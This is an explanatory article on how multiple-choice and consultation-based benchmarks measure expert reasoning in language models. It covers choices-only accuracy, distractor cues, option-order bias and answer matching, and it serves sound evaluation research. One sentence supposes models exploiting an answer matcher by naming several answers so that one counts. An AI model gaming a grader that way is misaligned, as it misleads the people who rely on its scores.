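# Multiple-choice benchmarks and benchmarks built from real consultations as measures of expert reasoning in language models

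## What are the two ways of testing a model against experts?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write replies to what a user types. Researchers compare these models with one another and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. They mainly use two kinds to compare models with experts. The first consists of exam questions with a list of options or a very short answer, so a computer can mark thousands of replies in minutes. The second, which is newer, uses questions that people have put to doctors, agronomists and other specialists. The model writes a complete reply, which is graded against what an expert wrote or would want to see in it. Researchers present scores from both kinds as measures of expert reasoning.

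### One problem in three forms

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) includes a medical question that shows the difference. A surgeon removes the thyroid gland of a 33-year-old man with cancer and has to tie off several bleeding vessels on the left side of the neck. Afterwards the man's blood calcium is low. The reader has to choose which damaged vessel caused this: a branch of the costocervical trunk, a branch of the external carotid artery, a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, or a tributary of the internal jugular vein.

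This is a multiple-choice question, which has a fixed list of options, one of them marked correct by the question's author. The wrong options are called distractors. The model receives the case and the four options and must answer with a letter. The correct answer here is the thyrocervical trunk, because one of its branches, the inferior thyroid artery, supplies blood to the small glands that keep blood calcium up.

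Without the list of options, the case becomes a short-answer item, which is a question without options whose correct answer is a word, number or short phrase. (Such an item is "synthetic" when a model wrote it from source material, such as a textbook.) The model being tested must name the vessel itself. Marking also gets slightly harder, because someone must decide whether "inferior thyroid artery" is the same answer as "a branch of the thyrocervical trunk". In answer matching, a model makes that decision by checking whether a free-text answer means the same as a given reference answer.

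Now suppose that nobody ran the blood tests. Two days later the man is at home and writes to his clinic that his lips and fingertips have started to tingle, and asks whether this is normal. He has no calcium level to give, and he does not think to mention muscle cramps or the tablets he is taking. His question is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out facts the expert needs to answer it well. The model receives his message, perhaps with a date or a photograph, and must write a full reply. A good reply would explain that tingling after this operation can mean low calcium, tell him to get a blood test promptly, and name the signs that should send him to an emergency department. It might also ask him a question. The exam tested only the name of the vessel, which would not help him.

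A consultation benchmark is a test built from questions that real people asked an expert or an assistant, answered in free text. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an agricultural example, draws on gardeners' and farmers' exchanges with university advisers.

### What counts as expert reasoning

Medical educators have tried to test reasoning for much longer than computer scientists have, and they do not agree on what it is. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, cite a count of 110 terms for it in the literature. They advise stating exactly what a test assesses, and in particular whether it assesses reasoning as an outcome (the diagnosis was right) or as a process (the doctor gathered the right information).

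To compare models with experts, it is easiest to define expert reasoning as a set of observable actions. The man with tingling fingers needs an adviser who can do five of these, and the three forms of question differ in how many of the five they can test.

| Task | Multiple-choice question | Short-answer item | Real consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem in incomplete information | In part; the author has already picked out the relevant facts | In part; the author has already picked out the relevant facts | Yes |
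| Deciding whether to ask for more | Only if one option is a test or a further question | Only if the item asks for the next step | Yes, if the grading gives credit for asking |
| Producing candidate answers unprompted | No | Yes, usually a single one | Yes |
| Weighing harms | In part, through a choice between listed actions | In part, through naming one action | Yes, if the grading covers harms |
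| Justifying the advice | No, unless someone also grades an explanation | No, unless someone also grades an explanation | Yes |

The right-hand column contains "ifs" because a consultation lets the model do all five things, but a carelessly designed grading scheme can leave most of them ungraded.

The questions in the left-hand column can test more than recall. The thyroid question takes several steps of inference, from low calcium to the glands to their blood supply. *Clinical Reasoning*, an overview of how to define, teach and assess the skill, describes multiple choice as a format that teachers mostly use to test knowledge but can adapt to more sophisticated tasks. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, are less hopeful. They cite education research finding that multiple-choice questions mainly test whether people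 can recall, understand and apply knowledge, and that it is hard to write ones that make people analyse or evaluate.

There is some direct evidence from human examinees that the two forms of test measure different things. *Analysing clinical reasoning characteristics using a combined methods approach* compares a test in which examinees interpret further findings in light of a provisional diagnosis they are given with open problems in which they must also come up with diagnoses. Agreement between the two sets of results was low, which is a reason not to assume that one kind of score can stand in for the other, though part of the disagreement may be noise, since two unreliable tests of the same skill would also disagree.

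A multiple-choice score also measures only the outcome, so a correct answer counts the same whether the model reached it by sound inference, elimination or luck. One check on this is choices-only accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it sees the options but not the question.

### Why multiple choice became the norm

Balepur and colleagues trace the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and researchers later worked with IBM to develop automatic scoring, which removed the labour of marking. Language-model researchers inherited an enormous stock of questions with answer keys.

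Hendrycks and colleagues also had a practical reason for using multiple choice. Some researchers at the time were already arguing for judging models by the text they write, but Hendrycks and colleagues replied that such text was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard metric. In their simpler test, software shows the model a question and records the probability it assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The most likely letter counts as the answer, so no one has to read the model's output to score it.

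MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. University students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The expertise in MMLU therefore comes from whoever wrote the practice material. Using free online sources also makes it more likely that test questions or answers are in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Balepur and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were in the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

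MMLU came with two human scores for comparison, but both are rough. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they knew it (about 87% on the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess elsewhere.

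GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. By early 2024 the leading models all scored 86% to 87%, too close together for the test to distinguish them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed a harder version, described in *MMLU-Pro*, to separate them again. They removed 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight smaller models could answer, added problems from other science and mathematics collections, and used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, with up to ten options each and 9.47 on average, so random guessing scores about 11% instead of 25%. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one percentage point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

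Writing good distractors was difficult. Among the questions taken from MMLU, reviewers found 1,953 options marked wrong that were in fact right, and human experts had to remove them. The reviewers also removed proofs, open-ended problems and other questions that do not suit multiple choice. This was sensible, but it means that MMLU-Pro covers only the part of each field that fits the format.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Other experts, who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, despite having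 free use of the web and spending more than half an hour per question on average. This gap is decent evidence that the questions require expertise and not just diligence.

Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard, the top score was 95.45% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it has saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Comparing that 95% with the experts' 65% is unfair to the experts, because their figure comes from the full set. On Diamond, both expert checkers score 100% because of how the questions were chosen.

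How common multiple choice is today depends on what one counts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, while 46.4% used free responses. Its share is higher in some of the collections that people consult when they choose a model. Balepur and colleagues found that it made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but only 32% in HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, still group the multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU under "expert reasoning".

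Multiple-choice benchmarks have become less useful in practice as models' scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls benchmarks obsolete if they combine text-only tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts can do within hours. It proposes giving up at least one of these features, such as easy grading, though every benchmark would then take more time and money.

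### What makes a score mean something

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues divide measurement into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task meant to exercise it, and a metric that turns performance into a number. For the thyroid question, the phenomenon might be "medical reasoning", the task is picking a vessel from a list of four, and the metric is the share of correct letters. Anyone who reads that percentage as a measure of medical reasoning assumes that the task exercises the ability and that the metric captures it. Of the benchmarks in the review, 53.4% came with some evidence that these assumptions were justified, and fewer than one in ten used a complete real-world task.

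Gordon and colleagues point out that validity belongs to a particular use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Evidence that an exam can identify which medical students are fit to pass a paediatrics course does not show that it can identify which doctors should practise unsupervised. Similarly, a high MMLU score may be good evidence that a model knows a lot of medicine but poor evidence that it can safely answer the man with tingling fingers.

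Representativeness is a narrower idea, meaning how closely the questions in a test resemble, in kind and frequency, those met in use. Exam questions can fall short of this in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Results on it would not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Balepur and colleagues estimate from collections of ChatGPT conversations that over 90% of requests call for generated text such as code, prose or explanations, and that only about 7% ask the model to evaluate or compare something it has been given. A test can also be unrepresentative on purpose, because rare emergencies are worth testing more often than they occur.

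Both kinds of benchmark grade replies against an expert standard, which is a reference answer or rubric made by experts. Many papers call it the ground truth. In a multiple-choice test, the standard is one letter per question, and the options don't show what the experts argued about. In a consultation benchmark, the standard may be the reply an expert actually sent, or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, specific to one case, that a reply should meet or avoid. A rubric for the man with tingling fingers might award points for advising a prompt calcium test and deduct them for telling him to wait until his next appointment. A model grader often applies the standard to each reply. This is a language model that scores another model's free-text replies, and it can also do so without an expert standard.

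### Three properties that people run together

Multiple-choice benchmarks and benchmarks built from real consultations differ in three separate design choices: where the questions come from, what form the answers take, and how the answers are graded. For medical exams, Gordon and colleagues similarly separate how a case is presented, how the examinee can respond, and how the response is scored.

Each choice can vary without the others. A real question can be made multiple-choice. For *AgMMU*, Gauba, Pi and colleagues (2025) took conversations between the public and agricultural advisers and had a model write three wrong answers to go with each right one. An invented question can also be answered freely. Epoch AI recounts that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI systems' written solutions by the criteria they apply to human contestants. A program can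 grade free answers by comparing them with a key, or a model or an expert can grade them. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a model's judgement and 13.0% on human ratings.

The distinction matters when explaining why models score lower on one benchmark than on another. Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. MMLU-Pro has six more options per question, but Wang and colleagues also removed the easy questions and added harder ones from other sources, so we can't tell from the drop alone how much the extra options contributed. A comparison of MMLU with a consultation benchmark is even harder to interpret, because the source of the questions, the form of the answers and the grading all change. The following sections examine these differences separately, beginning with the answer options.

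## How much can a model score without seeing the question?

Adding a list of options to a question changes the task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues describe the change formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Let Q be a question and A the set of all its correct answers. A model that sees only Q writes a reply R, which is right if it belongs to A. For the thyroid question, A contains "the thyrocervical trunk", "the inferior thyroid artery" and every other wording that names the same vessel.

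A multiple-choice question shows the model one of the possible correct answers alongside three wrong ones, and the model earns the point only if it picks the correct one. It therefore only has to distinguish that answer from three particular wrong answers, rather than produce a correct answer itself.

Picking the right answer from a list is easier than judging whether a single answer is right. Someone who can judge any single answer can solve every multiple-choice question by checking each option in turn. But someone who can always pick the best of four options may not be able to judge a single answer, because they rely on a guarantee that one of the options is right. Any feature that distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones is also enough to pick it, even if the feature has nothing to do with the question. For example, if the right option were always the longest, a model could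 answer every question by comparing lengths.

### Training a model on the options alone

To measure how well such features predict the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, to pick the correct option from the options alone, without seeing the question. Where a benchmark came with separate training questions, they used those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half. The scores below therefore come from questions that were not used in this training.

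| Benchmark | Random guessing | Choices-only accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the images hidden too) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

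Some of the cues are crude. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy. Nine of the options are in joules per kelvin, and the correct one is "0" without a unit. Another question asks which cell components bacteria lack, and the correct option lists six structures while most of the others list three. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached similar accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2, so a model does not need to be sophisticated to find these patterns.

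The last two rows of the table show how hard the cues are to remove. Other researchers had built GoldenSwag to fix HellaSwag's faults. Models that read only the options, without fine-tuning, scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored higher.

Distractors written by a language model seem to make it easier to answer without seeing the question. Choices-only accuracy was slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's extra options should make guessing harder. The fine-tuned model scored 39% on MMLU and 61% on an imitation of it made with YourBench, a tool that has a model write both questions and options from documents.

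The likely reason is a difference in style. When an exam author wrote the correct option and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the distractors, a classifier can learn to recognise GPT-4-Turbo's writing and rule out those options. For a question taken from MMLU, that would leave the original four options, on which the same method scored 39%, so recognising the added options would be enough to produce a score near 41%. Balepur and colleagues give the same explanation for HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, and they advise using one source for every option.

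None of this is a controlled test, since MMLU-Pro changed the questions as well as the options. Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a small but more direct comparison, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong options for 113 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. With the question hidden, the same model picked the correct option 38.1% of the time when the wrong options were its own and 27.4% when they were the human-written originals. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance.

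### What guessing does to a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and gets a share g of the remaining ones right by guessing. Then

score = p + (1 − p)g, and so p = (score − g) / (1 − g).

A score of 80% on a test with ten options per question could mean that the model knows nearly four-fifths of the material or about two-thirds, depending on how well it guesses. If it guesses blindly on what it doesn't know, g is 0.10 and p is 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. If it guesses as well as the fine-tuned model did on MMLU-Pro, g is 0.41 and p is 0.39/0.59, or 0.66.

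The second figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because its g of 0.41 comes from a model trained on that benchmark's own options. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model with the options, without fine-tuning, it scored 23%, which would put p at 0.74. In the formula, g should also be the success rate on only the questions the model does not know, but the experiment measured it on all questions. Questions with obvious cues may be the ones that a model could answer anyway.

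The correction matters less for the strongest current models than it did for earlier ones. At a score of 95%, p is 0.94 if g is the rate for blind guessing and 0.92 if g is 0.41.

### Do models use the cues when they can read the question?

The fine-tuning experiment shows that the options contain clues to the answer, but, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that a model uses them. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given the entropy question with all ten options and did not use the clue. The plain "0" was a cue to the correct answer, but the model worked through the physics instead, made a mistake, arrived at 2.88 and chose 3.2 as the nearest value.

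A contrast set tests systematically whether a model relies on the options alone, using pairs of questions with identical options but different correct answers. Balepur and colleagues describe a pair with the options "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that chooses based only on the options must get one of the two wrong. In earlier commonsense tests by two of these researchers, no model ranked high because of such shortcuts.

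A second reply to the worry about cues is that working from the options may itself take knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied how models do this. They gave twelve models 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (a set of school science questions), with and without the question text. All twelve beat random guessing from the options alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason in writing first raised accuracy from the options alone in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

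The models' written reasoning is more informative than their scores. One of the researchers sorted 180 samples of it by strategy. Some were as shallow as critics fear. In one case, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. This strategy stopped working when a gas stove replaced the engine. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out what the question was. With this last strategy, the guessed question matched the real one for 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers.

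Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. These samples passed three standard checks, such as whether another model could predict the chosen option from the reasoning, but the researchers treat them only as soft evidence.

### Separating harmless from harmful cues

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction to audit whole benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A model grader, GPT-5, compares the guess with the original. When most of the three models pick the correct option, the audit treats the success as harmless if the guessed question matches, since the models in effect solved the intended problem, and as a shortcut if it doesn't. The grader agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked.

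On TruthfulQA, the models picked the correct option 83% of the time without the question, but after filtering, only 6% of items counted as having a harmful shortcut. (The fine-tuned model's 83% was on version 2 of TruthfulQA, so the match is a coincidence.) The share of items with a harmful shortcut was 12% for MMLU, 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag. These figures may be somewhat high, because a lucky guess meets the same two conditions as a shortcut.

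The audit also found that ten models averaged 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on questions without them, pooled over twelve benchmarks. Removing the affected questions did not change the models' ranking. This is the best evidence I know of on whether shortcuts distort leaderboards, and it suggests that they mostly do not.

MMLU-Pro and MMLU both came out at 12% on this measure. This does not necessarily conflict with the fine-tuning results, because the two methods detect different things. A model trained on thousands of option lists can learn a difference in style that three models reading each list for the first time may miss. *BenchMarker* did find more poor distractors in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. Its graders judged that 17% of MMLU-Pro questions had implausible distractors, compared with 7% in MMLU, and that 22% had more than one correct answer, compared with 10%. One question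 asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct option is "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option, an error that lowers scores for reasons unrelated to chemistry.

### What the strongest models get from the options

On professional exams, the newest models can score well above chance with the question hidden. Ovcharov worked with 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's commission for selecting judges had published with their answers. He first showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options alone, in eight random orders, and discarded each question that it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the other models gained almost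 nothing from the options.

The stronger models may be using legal knowledge to rule out options. For example, one question asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". The civil code says "minor", so a reader who knows the code can reject "various" without seeing the question. Using 0.515 as g in the guessing formula would treat that legal knowledge as luck. But recognising a statute's wording takes much less expertise than applying the statute to a case, as judges do.

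The models might also have memorised the exam, which had been public since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it word for word, since nobody could derive an examiner's invented wrong answer from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases. When the question was hidden, it did no better on those items than on the rest, so memory does not seem to explain its score.

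A model's score without the question depends more on the form of the options than on the subject. In the four-option part of LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". With the question hidden, the options contain nothing a model could recognise, and GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

Results on medical exams are harder to interpret. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models the options for 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The strongest models succeeded about one time in four, and the weakest about one time in eleven. *From Small to Large* treats success as a possible sign of contamination, whereas the *BenchMarker* audit treats it as harmless inference. Each reading can be right for some questions, but a successful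 reconstruction alone doesn't show which one applies, so some of the successes that *BenchMarker* counts as harmless may come from memory.

Most of the medical score does not depend on reconstructing the question from the options. Models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, but every model answered most questions (between 56% and 71% of the total) correctly without being able to reconstruct them. The options may still have helped on those questions, since mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the same models had to answer without options.

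### Option order and missing answers

The order of the options can also distort a score. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 59.1% of one medical model's answers on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model chose A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions.

A model's preference for one answer position can raise its score above chance. On the Ukrainian exam, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions when it saw only the options. It scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance, because A was correct for 29% of the questions. To remove this effect, Ovcharov placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the options' content is right in each position as often as it picks that position, so its four accuracies add up to 100% and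 average 25%. An average above 25% therefore means that the model is using the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the correct option first and 65% with it last, a very strong position preference, but it averaged 36%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged 50%.

Changing the order of the answer options barely affects recent frontier models' scores when the question is included. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports results for 300 questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. Shuffling the options left Claude Opus 4.8 at 95.3%, moved GPT-5.5 from 96.0% to 96.7%, and changed the scores of Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.3 points each. On MedMCQA, the three models tested lost between 1.5 and 2.5 points. Position bias probably determines the answer mainly when a model has little other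 information.

Replacing the wrong options can show where a model's score came from. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that come with an image. Without the image, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly, where chance was 20%. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy fell to 20%. Its above-chance score had depended on the original wrong options, either because the model could rule them out or because it had seen that set of options before. When models could see the image, the same change made the questions easier, as one would expect.

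Accuracy fell when Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". They made this change to test whether near-perfect scores on medical exams come from reasoning or from familiar patterns. A model that reasons through the case should still be able to reject the remaining options, but one that looks for a familiar answer can no longer find one.

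A drop in score of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems. The change makes the task harder for anyone, human or model, because they must now establish that every remaining option is wrong instead of just finding the best one. Balepur and colleagues also list "none of the above" among the phrases that models favour or avoid regardless of content. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, so when that step is missing, the second best may be a defensible answer.

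More recent models still sometimes pick a wrong answer when the correct one is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* removed the correct option from each question, so the right response was to decline to choose. On MedQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to decline in 8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16%, with the other two models in between. On MedMCQA, the three models tested failed in 31% to 41% of cases, although they score above 80% on those questions in their normal form.

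## What happens to scores and rankings when the options are removed?

The most direct way to measure how much a list of options adds to a score is to ask the same questions with and without the list. The topic and source stay the same, so most of the change in the score should come from the answer format. The difficulty is in marking the free answers, because a person or an automated grader has to decide whether each one is right.

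### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues use answer matching to make that decision. Applied to the thyroid question, it has three steps:

1. The model being tested receives the question without the options. It can reason at length before it gives a final answer, such as "the inferior thyroid artery".
2. Another model, the matcher, receives the question, the final answer and the reference answer, "a branch of the thyrocervical trunk".
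3. The matcher decides whether the answer matches the reference in the context of the question, and outputs 1 or 0.

A reply can be more specific than the reference (so "Labrador" matches "dog"), but it must cover everything in the reference. Numbers can differ by at most 1%. The matcher is also instructed not to judge for itself whether the reply is correct.

A model grader with no reference answer has to make that judgement. It is given only the question and the reply, so marking the thyroid question correctly requires knowing which artery supplies the glands. A matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. But matching isn't always easier. If the task is to draw a network with a certain property, checking the property can be simpler than working out whether the drawing is equivalent to a reference drawing.

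### Which method agrees with correct marking?

MATH is a set of competition problems whose answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program can reliably mark free-form answers. It also has a multiple-choice version. Chandak and colleagues gave the hardest problems to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared the results of several marking methods with the program's, question by question.

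They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

Here Pₒ is the share of replies on which two markers agree, and m is the average share of replies they mark correct. A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, one marker grades every reply accurately, and the other passes them all. The markers agree on 70% of replies, but m is 0.85, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.745, and pi is −0.18.

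| Marking method | Scott's pi on MATH |
|---|---|
| Picking the option that the model rates as the likeliest continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Showing each option separately, for the model to call true or false | 0.43 |
| Model grader without a reference answer (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.98 |

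A 1.7-billion-parameter matcher with a reference answer did better than a grader almost 400 times its size without one. Checking each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions as correct. A method can therefore estimate average accuracy well while misidentifying which questions the model can answer.

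The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because a matcher marks the same reply that the program marked, whereas a multiple-choice score comes from a separate attempt at the question. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a second free attempt would probably also fall short of 0.97. But random variation does not explain why, in 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option for a question that it got wrong without options.

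### The human-graded study

Answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are often phrases, which a rule-based program cannot mark, so two of the researchers marked replies by hand. For MMLU-Pro they marked 800 replies, split equally between GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. For GPQA Diamond they marked 792, covering all four models' replies to all 198 questions. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had a single correct answer. The analysis used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both criteria.

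On these questions, the best matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Graders without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest reference-free graders came from accepting wrong answers.

The human markers could not be experts in every field, so they also compared replies with the reference answer. The study therefore validates the matching but not the answer key. It also did not test models that exploit the matcher, for example by naming several vessels so that one of them might count.

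Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models with and without answer options. On 126 GPQA Diamond questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 percentage points, and the best model scored 60% without them. Guessing accounts for about half of that drop. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 70%, a gain of ten points. That leaves at least ten points for other effects of the options, such as helping a model eliminate wrong answers or recognise the right one.

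Removing the options also changed the rankings. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small commercial models tuned for chat, moved up. Some open models moved down, including Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so only the larger changes in rank mean much. Changing the matcher barely affected the rankings.

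Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in this study, and less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. Models write more when they are given options, because they tend to solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't listed, start again or go through the options. The saving depends on the matcher. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $19 generating twelve models' free answers to medical questions, compared with $61 for a slightly larger set of multiple-choice answers. But their grader, Claude Sonnet 5, cost about $105 for the free answers and another task together. All these sums are tiny compared with the cost of expert marking.

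### What the filter removed

The fall in scores on GPQA Diamond applies only to questions that make sense without their options. Many questions do not, such as "Which of the following is correct?" For MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 rated how well each question would stand alone, and only about 5,500 of some 12,000 met the threshold. The human markers then rejected more than a third of the 800 they sampled from those. Filtering removed 72 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

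The remaining questions lean towards science and mathematics, where an answer is often a single number. The sets of law, psychology and history questions shrank most. So the evidence that answer matching works as well as a human marker comes mainly from questions with one indisputable answer, which are also the easiest to match.

In many expert fields, a question can have several good answers. The man with tingling fingers could reasonably be told to get his calcium checked today or to call the surgical team now, and a matcher that has only one of these as its reference might reject the other. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that matching gives no guarantee in such cases unless the benchmark lists every acceptable answer. Listing them all is feasible when a disease has three names, but much less so for a treatment plan, which is better suited to a rubric.

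Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They used text patterns to select exam questions that should work without options, and asked six medical experts to mark replies. The experts still threw out 167 of 1,200 items because of the question itself. On the 743 replies left after further exclusions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded with the reference answer, agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa (a statistic similar to Scott's pi) of 0.65. The experts agreed with each other at 0.92 on a set of control items, after the researchers removed one outlier.

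A senior doctor reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found several recurring causes. Some replies addressed a valid reading of the question that differed from the one the original options implied. Others contained made-up medical terms or errors in unnecessary detail, which the grader tended to miss. The agreement of 0.65 is well below the near-human results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and suggests that those results don't automatically carry over to medicine in another language.

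### The same medical questions in both formats

In the largest recent comparison, by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models scored lower without the options. The drops ranged from 24 to 40 percentage points and averaged 31. A veterinarian with clinical training checked 50 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 49, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the drops.

Part of the drop may also come from questions that can't be answered without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report filtering these out, and one item in the set reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Nobody could be expected to produce the intended statement from that. Such items may be one reason accuracy fell further on MedMCQA (36 points) than on MedQA (29 points), whose questions describe a patient.

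The models also wrote much less when they had no options. MedGemma 27B, a Google model specialised in medicine, used about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per question with options and 180 without, including the question itself, so it can hardly have reasoned step by step without them. Because the two MedGemma models' scores fell the most, Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on the options, but those models may have scored lower because they skipped the reasoning. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that two models trained on multiple-choice questions did worse with free answers, while a third model with similar training did not.

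Diagnostic cases should give a cleaner estimate of the effect of removing the options, because the question "What is the diagnosis?" still makes sense without them. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), removing the options from such cases lowered scores by 10 to 26 points.

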